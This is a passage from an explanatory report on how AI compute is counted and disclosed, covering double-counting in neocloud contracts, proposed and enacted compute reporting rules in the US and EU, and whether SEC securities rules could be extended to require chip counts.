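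All five entries are correct and add up to $34.1 billion, but there is only one cluster, and the developer will pay $9 billion for it. An investor studying each company's debts has good reason to look at every entry, while someone measuring compute needs to count the cluster once.

Real contracts overlap in the same way. Anthropic has agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, so the same computing counts toward both Microsoft's backlog and Anthropic's commitments. If Microsoft supplies part of it with GPUs rented from CoreWeave or Nebius, that part also counts toward that company's backlog.

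Chips and megawatts can be counted more than once too. Crusoe, a private neocloud and developer, built a campus in Abilene, Texas, and sold 92.3% of the joint venture that owns it to the investment firm Blue Owl. Oracle leases the campus, installs the chips and supplies OpenAI. Each of the eight buildings can hold up to 50,000 GB200s, so the campus can hold up to 400,000. A list that credited that full capacity to each of Crusoe, Blue Owl, Oracle and OpenAI would show 1.6 million.

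The usual remedy is to count at one point in the chain. Counting by site is the best way to measure how much compute exists, because a building has one location and a maximum power supply. Counting by owner shows who could sell or redirect the chips, and counting by final user shows which developers have the most compute for their models. Epoch AI keeps owners and users in separate datasets for this reason. Counting by user still needs a rule for computers that run a developer's models on someone else's cloud. Epoch AI estimates that such computers made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

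Meta's option on Nebius's unsold capacity creates the same risk as Nvidia's promise to CoreWeave, because another customer may rent the GPUs it covers.

### What private companies leave out

Four of the six largest neoclouds in Measured AI's mid-2026 survey were private companies: Crusoe, Nscale, Lambda and Fluidstack. Crusoe had contracted 4.9 GW, more than CoreWeave. None of them had to publish RPO, customers' shares of revenue or loan agreements in the US, so outsiders rely on the companies' own announcements and on partners that have to file reports.

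Those partners can reveal a lot. Ionic's lease covers one of Nscale's main US sites. Aker, a Norwegian investment company, owns 22.8% of Nscale and calls the stake its second-largest asset. Nscale also files with Companies House, the British company register, and those filings show that Nvidia held about 6% of Nscale's preferred shares. But the partners have no reason to publish a count of Nscale's chips or a full list of its customers.

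Among AI developers, OpenAI is the largest gap in the public filings. It submitted a confidential draft registration statement on 8 June 2026, a week after Anthropic, according to PitchBook (2026). The public cannot read that draft, and the most detailed accounts of OpenAI's business have come from leaks. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited results for 2025, which the *Financial Times* verified. They show costs of $34 billion, and Cape Fear Advisors calculates that close to half went to Microsoft.

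In total, OpenAI paid Microsoft about $17 billion. Microsoft paid CoreWeave about $3.4 billion in 2025, so even if all of that capacity served OpenAI, its cost would equal only a fifth of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. The accounts do not show which data centers OpenAI's money paid for, and some of it may have been Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue rather than payment for computing. An OpenAI S-1 would probably separate those payments and list the company's commitments, as Anthropic's did.

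Outsiders know least about deals in which neither the seller nor the buyer has to file public reports. Crusoe is developing a campus of up to 1.5 GW near Bloomington, Texas, for a tenant it has not named. That is as much power as CoreWeave had running at all its sites in June 2026. Lambda plans to install more than 10,000 Blackwell GPUs in Kansas City for a single unnamed customer. The public may never learn who is using the chips if the customer is private, though a listed company's accounts may eventually include the contract in a total.

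## What would a compute reporting rule ask for that securities law does not?

A compute reporting rule is a legal duty to tell a government or the public about AI chips, clusters, their users or large training runs. Such a rule could cover private companies such as Crusoe and Lambda, and could require them to report computing power and locations instead of dollars. The United States came close to adopting one in 2024, but as of December 2026 no general federal rule requires companies to report their AI chips, clusters or the size of their training runs. The European Union requires developers to report large training runs, but its AI law does not require the same of the cloud companies that supply the chips.

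### The rule that Commerce never finished

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of the most powerful AI models about their training runs, security and safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and computing power.

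Commerce began with a compulsory survey of developers on 26 January 2024. It then proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. Under the proposal, a company would notify the department's Bureau of Industry and Security every quarter if it did either of two things, or planned to within six months:

- train a model using more than 10²⁶ computational operations
- acquire, develop or come into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second.

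The notification would be short. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. After a quarter with reportable activity, a company with nothing new to report would have to say so for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop filing.

The legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about industries important to national defense. The bureau argued that military equipment would come to depend on advanced AI models, so the government needed to know who was building them and whether they were reliable. Critics doubted that Congress had meant the Act to support permanent reporting on a commercial technology.

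The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after it was signed and before Commerce had issued a final rule. The revocation left the Defense Production Act in place, so a later president could order similar reports without a new law, as long as Congress keeps the Act's information powers in force.

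The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75* explains that Biden's order also added record-keeping and reporting duties for foreign users of American cloud infrastructure, including those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2024, Commerce proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report such training runs, but it has not made that rule final either. The duty to report training runs came from Biden's order, while the identity checks also rest on an order that Trump signed in January 2021, which remained in force after Biden's was revoked.

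Even if the customer rule had taken effect, it would have produced few reports about CoreWeave's main business. The proposal covered foreign customers, and Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic are all American companies.

### Which duties exist in December 2026

The EU's AI Act contains the most direct reporting duty in force. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose AI models have had to document the computing power and time used for training, and to give that information to regulators on request. A developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model passes 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

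Under the AI Act, a developer that trained such a model on CoreWeave's GPUs would have to report the training run if it offered the model in the EU, but CoreWeave would have nothing to report. A different EU law requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their location, energy use and other details every year, but the Commission publishes only aggregates.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also covers developers. It applies to those above the 10²⁶ threshold but does not require them to report exactly how much compute they used. Large developers must publish a safety framework. All covered developers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

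An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required more of cloud providers. According to LegiPlex's summary, anyone operating a large computing cluster would have needed written procedures for customers renting enough compute to train a covered model, including an assessment of whether the customer intended to train one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and SB 53 left the requirement out.

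States can still add such duties. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals from members of Congress for regulating the most advanced models. It finds that each includes a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations and a power to block dangerous models. All three focus on the developer and its models.

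Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. None of its 22 definitions covers a cloud provider, a data center or a cluster. The strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, so published accounts could help outsiders judge which companies the Act would cover. Representative Lori Trahan has since produced a revised version. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the original as pending in committee.

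Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November 2026 and draft text in early December. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties.

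One provision of the SAFE draft could lead to compute reporting. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, make developers set and follow limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one of the main inputs, and a government cannot enforce a limit on compute without some way to measure it. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the bill's measures would start only 18 months after it became law.

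Two narrower bills would require more physical information. A federal proposal would require AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). California state senator Josh Becker proposed the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December. It would require large developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The reports would be subject to independent verification.

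| Rule or bill | Who would report | Information about compute | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and Commerce's proposed rule | Developers and cluster owners | Large training runs and clusters | Order revoked, rule never final |
| Customer identification rule | US cloud providers | Foreign customers training certain large models | Never final |
| EU AI Act | Developers | Training compute | In force |
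| California SB 53 | Developers | None beyond the threshold | In force |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developers | Training compute decides who is covered | In House committee |
| MONITOR Act | Developers | Main duty is approval before release | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers | Possible limits on development inputs | Discussion draft |
| Barragán and Beyer's bill | Data centers above 50 MW | Yearly environmental footprint | Bill |
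| Keeping Human Control of AI Act | Large developers | Monthly split of compute by use | California bill |

Some legislators want to move away from compute thresholds. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would define a frontier model by what it can do, as King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains. The law could then cover a dangerous model trained with little compute, but regulators would have to test a model to find out whether the law applied, whereas a developer can usually calculate a training run's compute in advance.

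### How large is a cluster of 10²⁰ operations per second?

Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second without "sparsity", a technique that raises the theoretical speed by skipping some calculations. At that speed, about 101,000 chips would reach 10²⁰ operations per second. But that count depends on the precision, which is how many bits the chip uses for each number. DatacenterDynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* noted that the order did not specify the precision. Commerce's proposal excluded sparsity and explained how to count a multiplication followed by an addition, but it didn't settle the precision either.

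Developers can also train models with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for the chips' relative speed and power. The power figures include other computing equipment in the data center.

| Chip | Precision | Chips needed to reach 10²⁰ | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | About 101,000 | 146 MW |
| H100 | 8-bit | About 51,000 | 73 MW |
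| GB200 | 16-bit | About 40,000 | 84 MW |
| GB200 | 8-bit | About 20,000 | 42 MW |

A company with 60,000 H100s in one cluster would be below the threshold at 16-bit precision and above it at 8-bit, so a final rule would have needed to specify which precision to use.

CoreWeave had more than 250,000 GPUs in 32 data centers at the end of 2024, an average of about 7,800 per site. If they were all H100s, the average site would have had only 8% of the computing power needed to reach the reporting threshold at 16-bit precision. CoreWeave would have had no reportable cluster if it spread its chips evenly, but it could have had two if it concentrated them, or as many as four at 8-bit precision. The published totals for GPUs and sites therefore don't show whether CoreWeave had any cluster that Commerce wanted companies to report.

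By 2026 the average was even more misleading. In March 2026, the site at Denton, Texas, had 50,000 or more Grace Blackwell GPUs. If these were GB200s in a single cluster, they could perform about 1.25 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 16-bit precision, enough to exceed the threshold under either reading.

A compute reporting rule may also depend on how the machines are connected. Biden's order counted machines in a single data center with network links above 100 gigabits per second. Commerce's proposal raised the threshold to 300 gigabits per second and no longer specified a single data center, so two neighboring buildings with fast enough links between them might have counted as one cluster. An outsider couldn't tell whether they did without knowing the network design as well as the number of chips in each building.

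A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold, running at 40% of its theoretical speed, would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. A cluster half as fast would take 58 days, which is still practical for a training run. The developer would have had to report that run, even though the cluster's owner would not have had to report the cluster. The same run would have taken about a year at an average CoreWeave site from 2024.

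### The case for making cloud providers report

Developers know the most about their own training runs, but a government that relies only on them cannot independently find a run they fail to report. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued for applying an approach from banking to cloud companies. Banks must verify who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. Cloud companies would verify the identity of customers who rent compute above a threshold, keep records, and report high-risk customers.

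Egan and Heim argued that this would allow more precise controls than restricting chip exports. A seller has little control over a chip once it has left the country, but a cloud provider can limit how much compute a customer uses and cut off access later. They also wanted the threshold to change over time so that it would keep covering the most advanced developers without burdening everyone else.

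*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Tim Fist, Egan and colleagues, proposed that cloud providers secure the machines, keep records, verify what customers report and enforce the rules. Its most important technical argument was that a provider can learn roughly how much compute a workload used, and whether it was more like training or inference, without reading the customer's data or code.

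Billing records alone put an upper limit on how much computation a customer could have performed. A customer that rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days could perform at most about 1.03 × 10²⁶ operations at 16-bit precision, or about 4 × 10²⁵ at a more realistic 40% of full speed. A provider could rule out a reportable training run for any customer renting much less capacity than this, without looking at the servers. For larger customers, it would need data on how heavily the chips were used.

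Power use and network traffic can help distinguish training from inference. Large training runs keep many chips working together for weeks and send a lot of data between them, while inference load tends to follow user demand. These patterns are not conclusive, because a customer could mix the two or disguise one as the other. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practicing tasks, also makes the distinction harder, because much of its compute goes into generating the model's attempts, which is itself inference.

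Reports from several providers would also make it harder to avoid a threshold by splitting a training run. A developer could rent 40,000 H100s from each of three companies and stay below a 100,000-chip threshold at each one. Only someone who received all three reports could see that the total was 120,000. Training one model across distant data centers is difficult, but developers have become better at it.

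Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommended using compute as a first filter to identify models for closer examination, because it is easy to measure but does not determine how dangerous a model is. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028. If that forecast is right, a fixed threshold would bring in many more reports than Commerce expected, including some on models well behind the most advanced.

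In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues considered stronger checks, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programs. Many of the technical tools still needed development and testing, so for now a reporting rule would have to rely mainly on company records, inspections and comparisons between different companies' reports.

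### Confidentiality, security and cost

Cloud customers have good commercial reasons to keep their use of compute private. A competitor that knew when OpenAI started a large training run, and on how many chips, could estimate when the next model would appear. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI even limits the usage statistics that CoreWeave may collect.

Commerce proposed to treat everything it received as confidential. The Defense Production Act prohibits publication unless the president decides that withholding the information would harm national defense. Confidentiality would address most of the concern about competitors, but the public would learn very little from the reports.

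Security is a more serious objection. A file that listed the country's largest AI clusters, their locations and their defenses would be valuable to foreign spies. Commerce called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it, but its draft had companies send their quarterly notifications by email. In 2023, hackers whom US officials linked to China had broken into the email account of the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The government could reduce the risk by asking for less detail, keeping the records on isolated systems or leaving most of them with the companies for inspectors to examine.

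The direct cost looks small. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds and that the survey would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or $100,000 at $300 an hour, which is trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars on GPUs. Identity checks on every cloud customer would cost far more, and small providers would bear part of that cost, which is a good reason to set a high threshold.

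Strict American rules could also push customers toward foreign cloud companies. This matters less while US companies control so many of the most advanced chips, but that advantage may not last. Egan and Heim therefore recommended working with other governments on similar rules.

### Comparing the two systems

Commerce's 2024 proposal is the best basis for comparison because it was the most detailed American attempt at such a rule. The table's entries for location and computing power come from Biden's order. The proposal would have collected those details through follow-up questions.

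| Item | Securities filings | Commerce's 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that report to the SEC | US persons above either threshold, including private companies |
| Chips | Cost in dollars | Total computing power of each reportable cluster |
| Location | Main properties in general terms | Location of each reportable cluster |
| Cluster size | No specific duty | Whether it exceeds 10²⁰ operations per second |
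| Customer | Revenue share at 10% or more, often without a name | No specific duty to name a cluster's tenants |
| Workload | No specific duty | Training runs above 10²⁶ operations |
| Timing | Quarterly, about six weeks after the period for CoreWeave | Quarterly, about two weeks after the period, with plans for six months |
| Verification | Yearly audit of the accounts | Follow-up questions, with legal power to inspect |
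| Audience | Public | Government, in confidence |
| Penalty | Investor lawsuits, SEC action and criminal penalties | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison for willful failure |

A compute reporting rule would improve on securities law most by requiring more companies to report. Commerce's definition covered American individuals, companies and other organizations, as well as anyone located in the United States, so OpenAI, Crusoe and Lambda would have had the same duties as CoreWeave. The definition included an American company's foreign branches but did not mention its foreign subsidiaries. A CoreWeave cluster in Sweden might be reportable if the American parent company owned the servers, but harder to reach if a Swedish subsidiary did.

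Reporting compute in operations per second would also remove much of the guesswork about chip prices and types. A regulator with a figure for each cluster would not need to estimate CoreWeave's mix of chips, which is the main uncertainty in outsiders' estimates of its fleet. The regulator would still need another source for clusters below the reporting threshold, which could make up a large part of a fleet.

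The proposal was weaker on customers, because the four topics the bureau had to ask about all concerned AI models, although it could add others. CoreWeave might have reported a cluster and OpenAI a training run without either naming the other. The bureau would then have had to match the two reports or ask more questions. Its power to do so would have helped when Microsoft was the intermediary, because OpenAI would have had to report its own large training runs no matter who rented the chips for it. Compute that OpenAI used only to answer ChatGPT users' questions would not have counted toward the training threshold.

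The rule's main timing advantage was advance notice of plans for the next six months, from which the government would have learned about a large cluster before it opened. For quarterly reporting, the advantage was smaller than the due dates suggest. A notification covering the third quarter of 2026 would have been due on 15 October, four weeks before CoreWeave filed its 10-Q on 12 November. But the details would have come only after the bureau sent its questions and the company took up to 30 days to reply, so they could easily have arrived after the 10-Q.

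Neither securities law nor the proposed reporting rule provides for a routine independent count of chips. Auditors test the dollar value of CoreWeave's equipment. The proposed rule did not require audits, although the Defense Production Act allows the government to inspect records and premises and take sworn testimony.

The dispute over Megaspeed shows why inspection matters. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about allegations that Megaspeed had been used to divert Nvidia chips to China. Huang said he was unaware of any diversion. Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed, Hashim and colleagues report. A supplier's shipping records can show how many chips it sent, but somebody has to visit the data center to confirm that they are still there.

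### Where securities filings do better

Securities law has an advantage over every American compute reporting proposal because companies already have to obey it. Its main duties come from statutes and have lasted since the 1930s, while one president created the reporting duties in Executive Order 14110 and the next removed them. Investors can also sue over misleading filings without waiting for a government agency to act. Individuals face up to 20 years in prison for willful violations of the Securities Exchange Act, far more than the maximum under the information rules of the Defense Production Act.

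The filings also cover matters that Commerce would not have asked about, including the prices in large contracts, the debt that financed the chips, delays that threaten revenue and guarantees between companies. A regulator could use this information to find reports that looked wrong. For example, it would have reason to investigate a company that borrowed $2.6 billion for a cluster and then reported no large cluster.

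Because securities filings are public, some of this checking can happen without a regulator. Researchers, journalists and investors have matched CoreWeave's customers, lenders and landlords across many companies' documents, and they can correct one another's mistakes. Under Commerce's proposal, only officials would have seen the reports, so the public would still have had to learn about a cluster such as Denton from other sources, including the filings of its owner, Core Scientific.

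## Could securities law be extended to cover compute?

CoreWeave's filings are public, and investors can already sue over false figures in them, so a government that wanted to know more about compute might require listed companies to report on it. The SEC could try to write that requirement under its existing powers, or Congress could order the SEC to write it.

### What the SEC may ask for

The Securities Act of 1933 lists 32 items for a company to disclose when it registers shares for sale to the public, including its business, capital structure and material contracts. The SEC may require other information that is "necessary or appropriate in the public interest or for the protection of investors". The Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which governs regular reports, lists 12 categories of information. The SEC decides how much detail each needs and can substitute information "of comparable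 character" when a category doesn't suit a class of companies.

Those words could cover almost anything an investor might want to know, but the SEC now reads them narrowly. Its *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) argues that new disclosure items must resemble those Congress listed, which concern a company's "business or financial characteristics". The provisions do not mention materiality, but the SEC reasons that immaterial information does not protect investors. It also relies on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance.

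If courts accept this reading, any requirement not closely tied to the listed items or to financial information will be at risk, according to *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Risk Disclosure Rule*, an analysis by Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program.

Even so, a requirement for CoreWeave to report how many chips it has could probably survive. GPUs are a neocloud's main productive asset, and SEC rules already require companies to describe their principal properties, where material, well enough to inform investors about "productive capacity" and "extent of utilization". The SEC could issue guidance that, for a company renting out compute, this means the number of chips of each model and the share in use. It issued similar guidance in 2010 on how existing rules applied to climate change.

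Oil companies already report a physical quantity alongside their accounts: their proved reserves, in barrels, by region. Congress helped bring this about in 1975, when it told the SEC to ensure that oil and gas producers followed suitable accounting practices so that the government could build a reliable energy database. A neocloud could similarly report how many H100s and GB200s it has in each region.

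The SEC would also have a fairly strong legal basis for restoring its pre-2020 rule on naming large customers. If it did, CoreWeave would probably have to name Customer B.

Requiring companies to disclose the addresses of individual clusters or the size of customers' training runs would be much harder to justify, because those details matter more to a security agency than to investors. A rule limited to material compute would apply to CoreWeave, which already discloses a lot, but might let Google leave out a cluster as large as any of CoreWeave's. Extending the rule to all compute would invite the objections that the SEC now makes to its own climate rule.

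### Conflict minerals

Congress can avoid the problem by ordering the disclosure itself. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, it tried to cut off money to armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by making listed companies investigate their use of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. Under the SEC's 2012 rule, a company whose products need these minerals must ask where they came from. If the minerals may have come from Congo or a neighboring country, the company must investigate its supply chain and, in many cases, file a report. The rule applies to any quantity of the minerals, whether or not they are material to investors.

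The National Association of Manufacturers sued over the rule. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of it in 2014, but held that the government could not make companies state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The judges considered this a forced confession of moral responsibility, which violated the First Amendment. They reached the same result in 2015 after reconsidering the case. The manufacturers had not objected to the rest of the report on free speech grounds, so the court did not decide whether requiring the factual parts also violated the First Amendment.

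A chip count looks more like those factual parts than like the label. A rule that made CoreWeave describe a cluster as dangerous would be easier to challenge than one that made it report a chip count.

Enforcement also weakened in 2017, when SEC staff announced that they would not recommend action against companies that asked about the minerals' origin but skipped the fuller investigation and audit. Many companies had already reported that they could not trace their minerals, which pass through several traders and smelters before reaching a factory. A compute rule that required companies to disclose the final user could run into the same problem, since CoreWeave may not know whose models run on the servers it rents to Microsoft.

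### Climate risks

The SEC had no comparable order from Congress when it voted three to two to adopt its climate rule on 6 March 2024. The rule would have required larger companies to report material greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they bought, and to pay an outside firm to check the figures. Nearly all listed companies would have had to describe any board oversight of climate risks, even if the risks were immaterial, and report severe-weather losses above certain thresholds.

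Opponents of the SEC's climate rule sued within weeks of its adoption, and the SEC suspended the rule on 4 April 2024 while the case went ahead. After the change of administration, the SEC voted in March 2025 to stop defending the rule. The appeals court declined to decide the case without the SEC's defense and put the lawsuits on hold that September. On 29 May 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind the whole rule, according to its fact sheet. No company has had to comply. Law360's *SEC Climate Rule Reversal May Spark Fresh Lawsuit* reports that investor advocates question whether the reversal is legal.

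Several of the SEC's reasons for rescinding its climate disclosure rule would apply to compute. The SEC argues that climate change is outside its expertise and that Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency the job of collecting emissions data. Similarly, the Commerce Department knows more about AI chips than the SEC does. The SEC also points out that Congress considered bills on climate disclosure and did not pass them.

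The SEC's other objections carry less weight for compute. The SEC argues that limiting the rule to material emissions saved companies little, because they had to measure their emissions to judge whether the amount was material, but CoreWeave already counts its GPUs. The SEC also argues that the rule intruded on state corporate law by pressing boards to manage climate risks in a particular way. Requiring only a count of chips would not put that kind of pressure on boards.

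### Cyber incidents

The SEC's 2023 rule on cyber incidents also rests on the agency's general powers, but companies have been filing under it since December of that year. A company must file an 8-K describing the incident's nature, scope, timing and effect within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company may leave out technical details that would hinder its response to the incident. The attorney general can delay publication if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

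The rule soon had odd results. In November 2023 a ransomware gang, AlphV, complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a software company it claimed to have attacked, had not reported the breach. Some companies used the new 8-K item to report incidents they had not found to be material, and in May 2024 an SEC official asked companies to report such incidents under a different item.

Like the cyber rule, a compute rule could let the attorney general delay disclosure, to keep a military cluster out of the filings. The cyber rule is a weaker model for the duty to disclose, because a serious breach is an unexpected loss that can move a share price within hours. By contrast, CoreWeave plans its clusters long in advance, and investors already see much of the spending.

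### Would a compute item be worth having?

The SEC has penalized a company for misreporting physical quantities before. In 2004, Shell paid it a $120 million penalty after overstating its oil and gas reserves by 4.47 billion barrels, or about 23%. Shell was a foreign company with shares listed in the United States, so the case also shows that the SEC can police reports of physical quantities abroad. If companies had to disclose their compute in SEC filings, the SEC could use its existing enforcement powers, and the reported figures would be public.

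Standard formats would also help. Companies already attach machine-readable tags to the figures in their accounts. If they reported chip counts by model in the same format, anyone could convert the counts to H100-equivalents and compare CoreWeave with Nebius without guessing how each defines its power figures. But the SEC now maintains that comparability alone cannot justify a rule.

Publication could expose sensitive sites if it were detailed enough. National or regional totals would give a saboteur little help, and landlords already publish the locations of large clusters such as the one in Denton. A complete list of addresses, chips and tenants would be far more dangerous, and unlike a confidential report to Commerce, every foreign intelligence service could read it.

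A harder problem is that companies can avoid the rules by staying private. The number of companies listed in the United States has roughly halved since the late 1990s. SEC chairman Paul Atkins blames much of the decline on the burden of the agency's rules. *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs* (2020), by Michael Ewens and Joan Farre-Mensa, puts more weight on legal changes that made it easier to raise money privately.

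Counting chips would cost too little to keep a neocloud off the stock market. The SEC estimated in 2024 that its much broader climate rule would cost a company between $197,000 and $739,000 a year on average, while CoreWeave's interest alone was $846 million in the third quarter of 2026. Customers' desire for secrecy could matter more. Crusoe has contracted more power than CoreWeave without going public, and a developer that wanted to hide the size of its cluster could rent from Crusoe instead. The rule might therefore move some compute out of public view even if no company delisted.

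Securities law also could not reach most foreign owners of chips. The SEC can add items to the annual report that Nebius files, as it tried to do with climate disclosures, but it cannot require the same of Huawei, which is not listed anywhere.

### Half-yearly reports

The SEC is currently trying to reduce disclosure. On 5 May 2026 it proposed, in *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), letting companies replace their quarterly 10-Qs with one half-yearly report, Form 10-S. Cohen, Downes and colleagues write in *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026) that the new form would require the same kinds of information as a 10-Q but cover six months. Companies would still file 8-Ks on major events, according to Particle.news' *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*. The change would not affect foreign issuers such as Nebius.

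CoreWeave's customer figures for 2026 show what outsiders could lose. The half-yearly row in the table combines the first two quarters. The yearly row assumes that CoreWeave meets its revenue forecast, Microsoft pays another $0.9 billion in the fourth quarter, and Customer B again provides 30% of revenue.

| Period in 2026 | Microsoft's share | Customer B's share |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 45% | 20% |
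| Second quarter | 36% | 26% |
| Third quarter | 24% | 30% |
| First half | 40% | 23% |
| Full year, projected | 28% | 28% |

The half-yearly report would have shown Microsoft well ahead of Customer B. The next accounts, in early 2027, might show the two level, and outsiders could not tell that Customer B had overtaken Microsoft by September. Readers would also lack the March balance sheet, where unpaid invoices gave the first sign of Customer C.

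CoreWeave might keep reporting every quarter by choice. Robert Pozen, Suresh Nallareddy and Shivaram Rajgopal found in *Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies* (2017) that fewer than 10% of companies had stopped quarterly reporting by the end of 2015, after the United Kingdom dropped its requirement in 2014. But a voluntary results release can leave out the notes to the accounts, where the customer table appears. Lenders would still receive whatever information their contracts require.

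Opposition to the proposal has been heavy. Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), a campaign page, reports more than 200,000 comments and cites an Ohio State University tracker that found 99% of them opposed. According to Almazora's *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (2026), the CFA Institute and two other professional bodies warned that half-yearly reports would widen information gaps between investors. Even so, Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* (2026), a law firm alert dated 1 September, said final rules were widely expected soon.

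### Lighter rules for newly listed companies

A second proposal, from 19 May 2026, could affect CoreWeave more directly. According to Cleary (2026), the SEC would extend the lighter rules for small and newly listed companies to about 81% of reporting companies. The full rules would apply only to companies whose publicly held shares are worth at least $2 billion. CoreWeave is well above that threshold, but Proskauer's *SEC Proposes Significant Overhaul of Filer Status Framework* explains that no company of any size would face the full rules until it had been reporting for 60 months. CoreWeave would therefore not face them until 2030.

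The most serious loss would be the auditor's report on internal controls, which WilmerHale's *SEC Rulemaking Updates* (2026) lists among the exemptions. For CoreWeave, whose controls have known weaknesses, the first such report might come in early 2031 instead of early 2027. CoreWeave could also publish two years of audited accounts instead of three. Its 10-K for 2025 would then have left out Microsoft's 35% share of 2023 revenue, though the prospectus would still have included it.

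The SEC is also reviewing Regulation S-K, its main rules for disclosure outside the financial statements. Atkins argues that the current rules bury important facts under immaterial ones, according to DLA Piper's *SEC Proposes Comprehensive Reform Of Regulation S-K*. Hunton's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies* forecasts a proposal that may cover risk factors, litigation and cybersecurity. CoreWeave named Microsoft in its risk factors, so shortening that section could leave readers knowing Microsoft only as "Customer A". The review is less likely to affect the customer percentages and RPO, because they are required by accounting standards, which a separate board writes.

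Shareholders may also lose a way to ask for compute figures. In September 2026 the SEC proposed to end the rule that requires companies to put qualifying shareholder proposals to a vote. Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency* criticizes the change because journalists and researchers use such proposals. At CoreWeave, the founders' votes could defeat any such proposal. At Microsoft or Amazon, where no founder has a majority of votes, shareholders would have a better chance of winning a vote on publishing chip counts.
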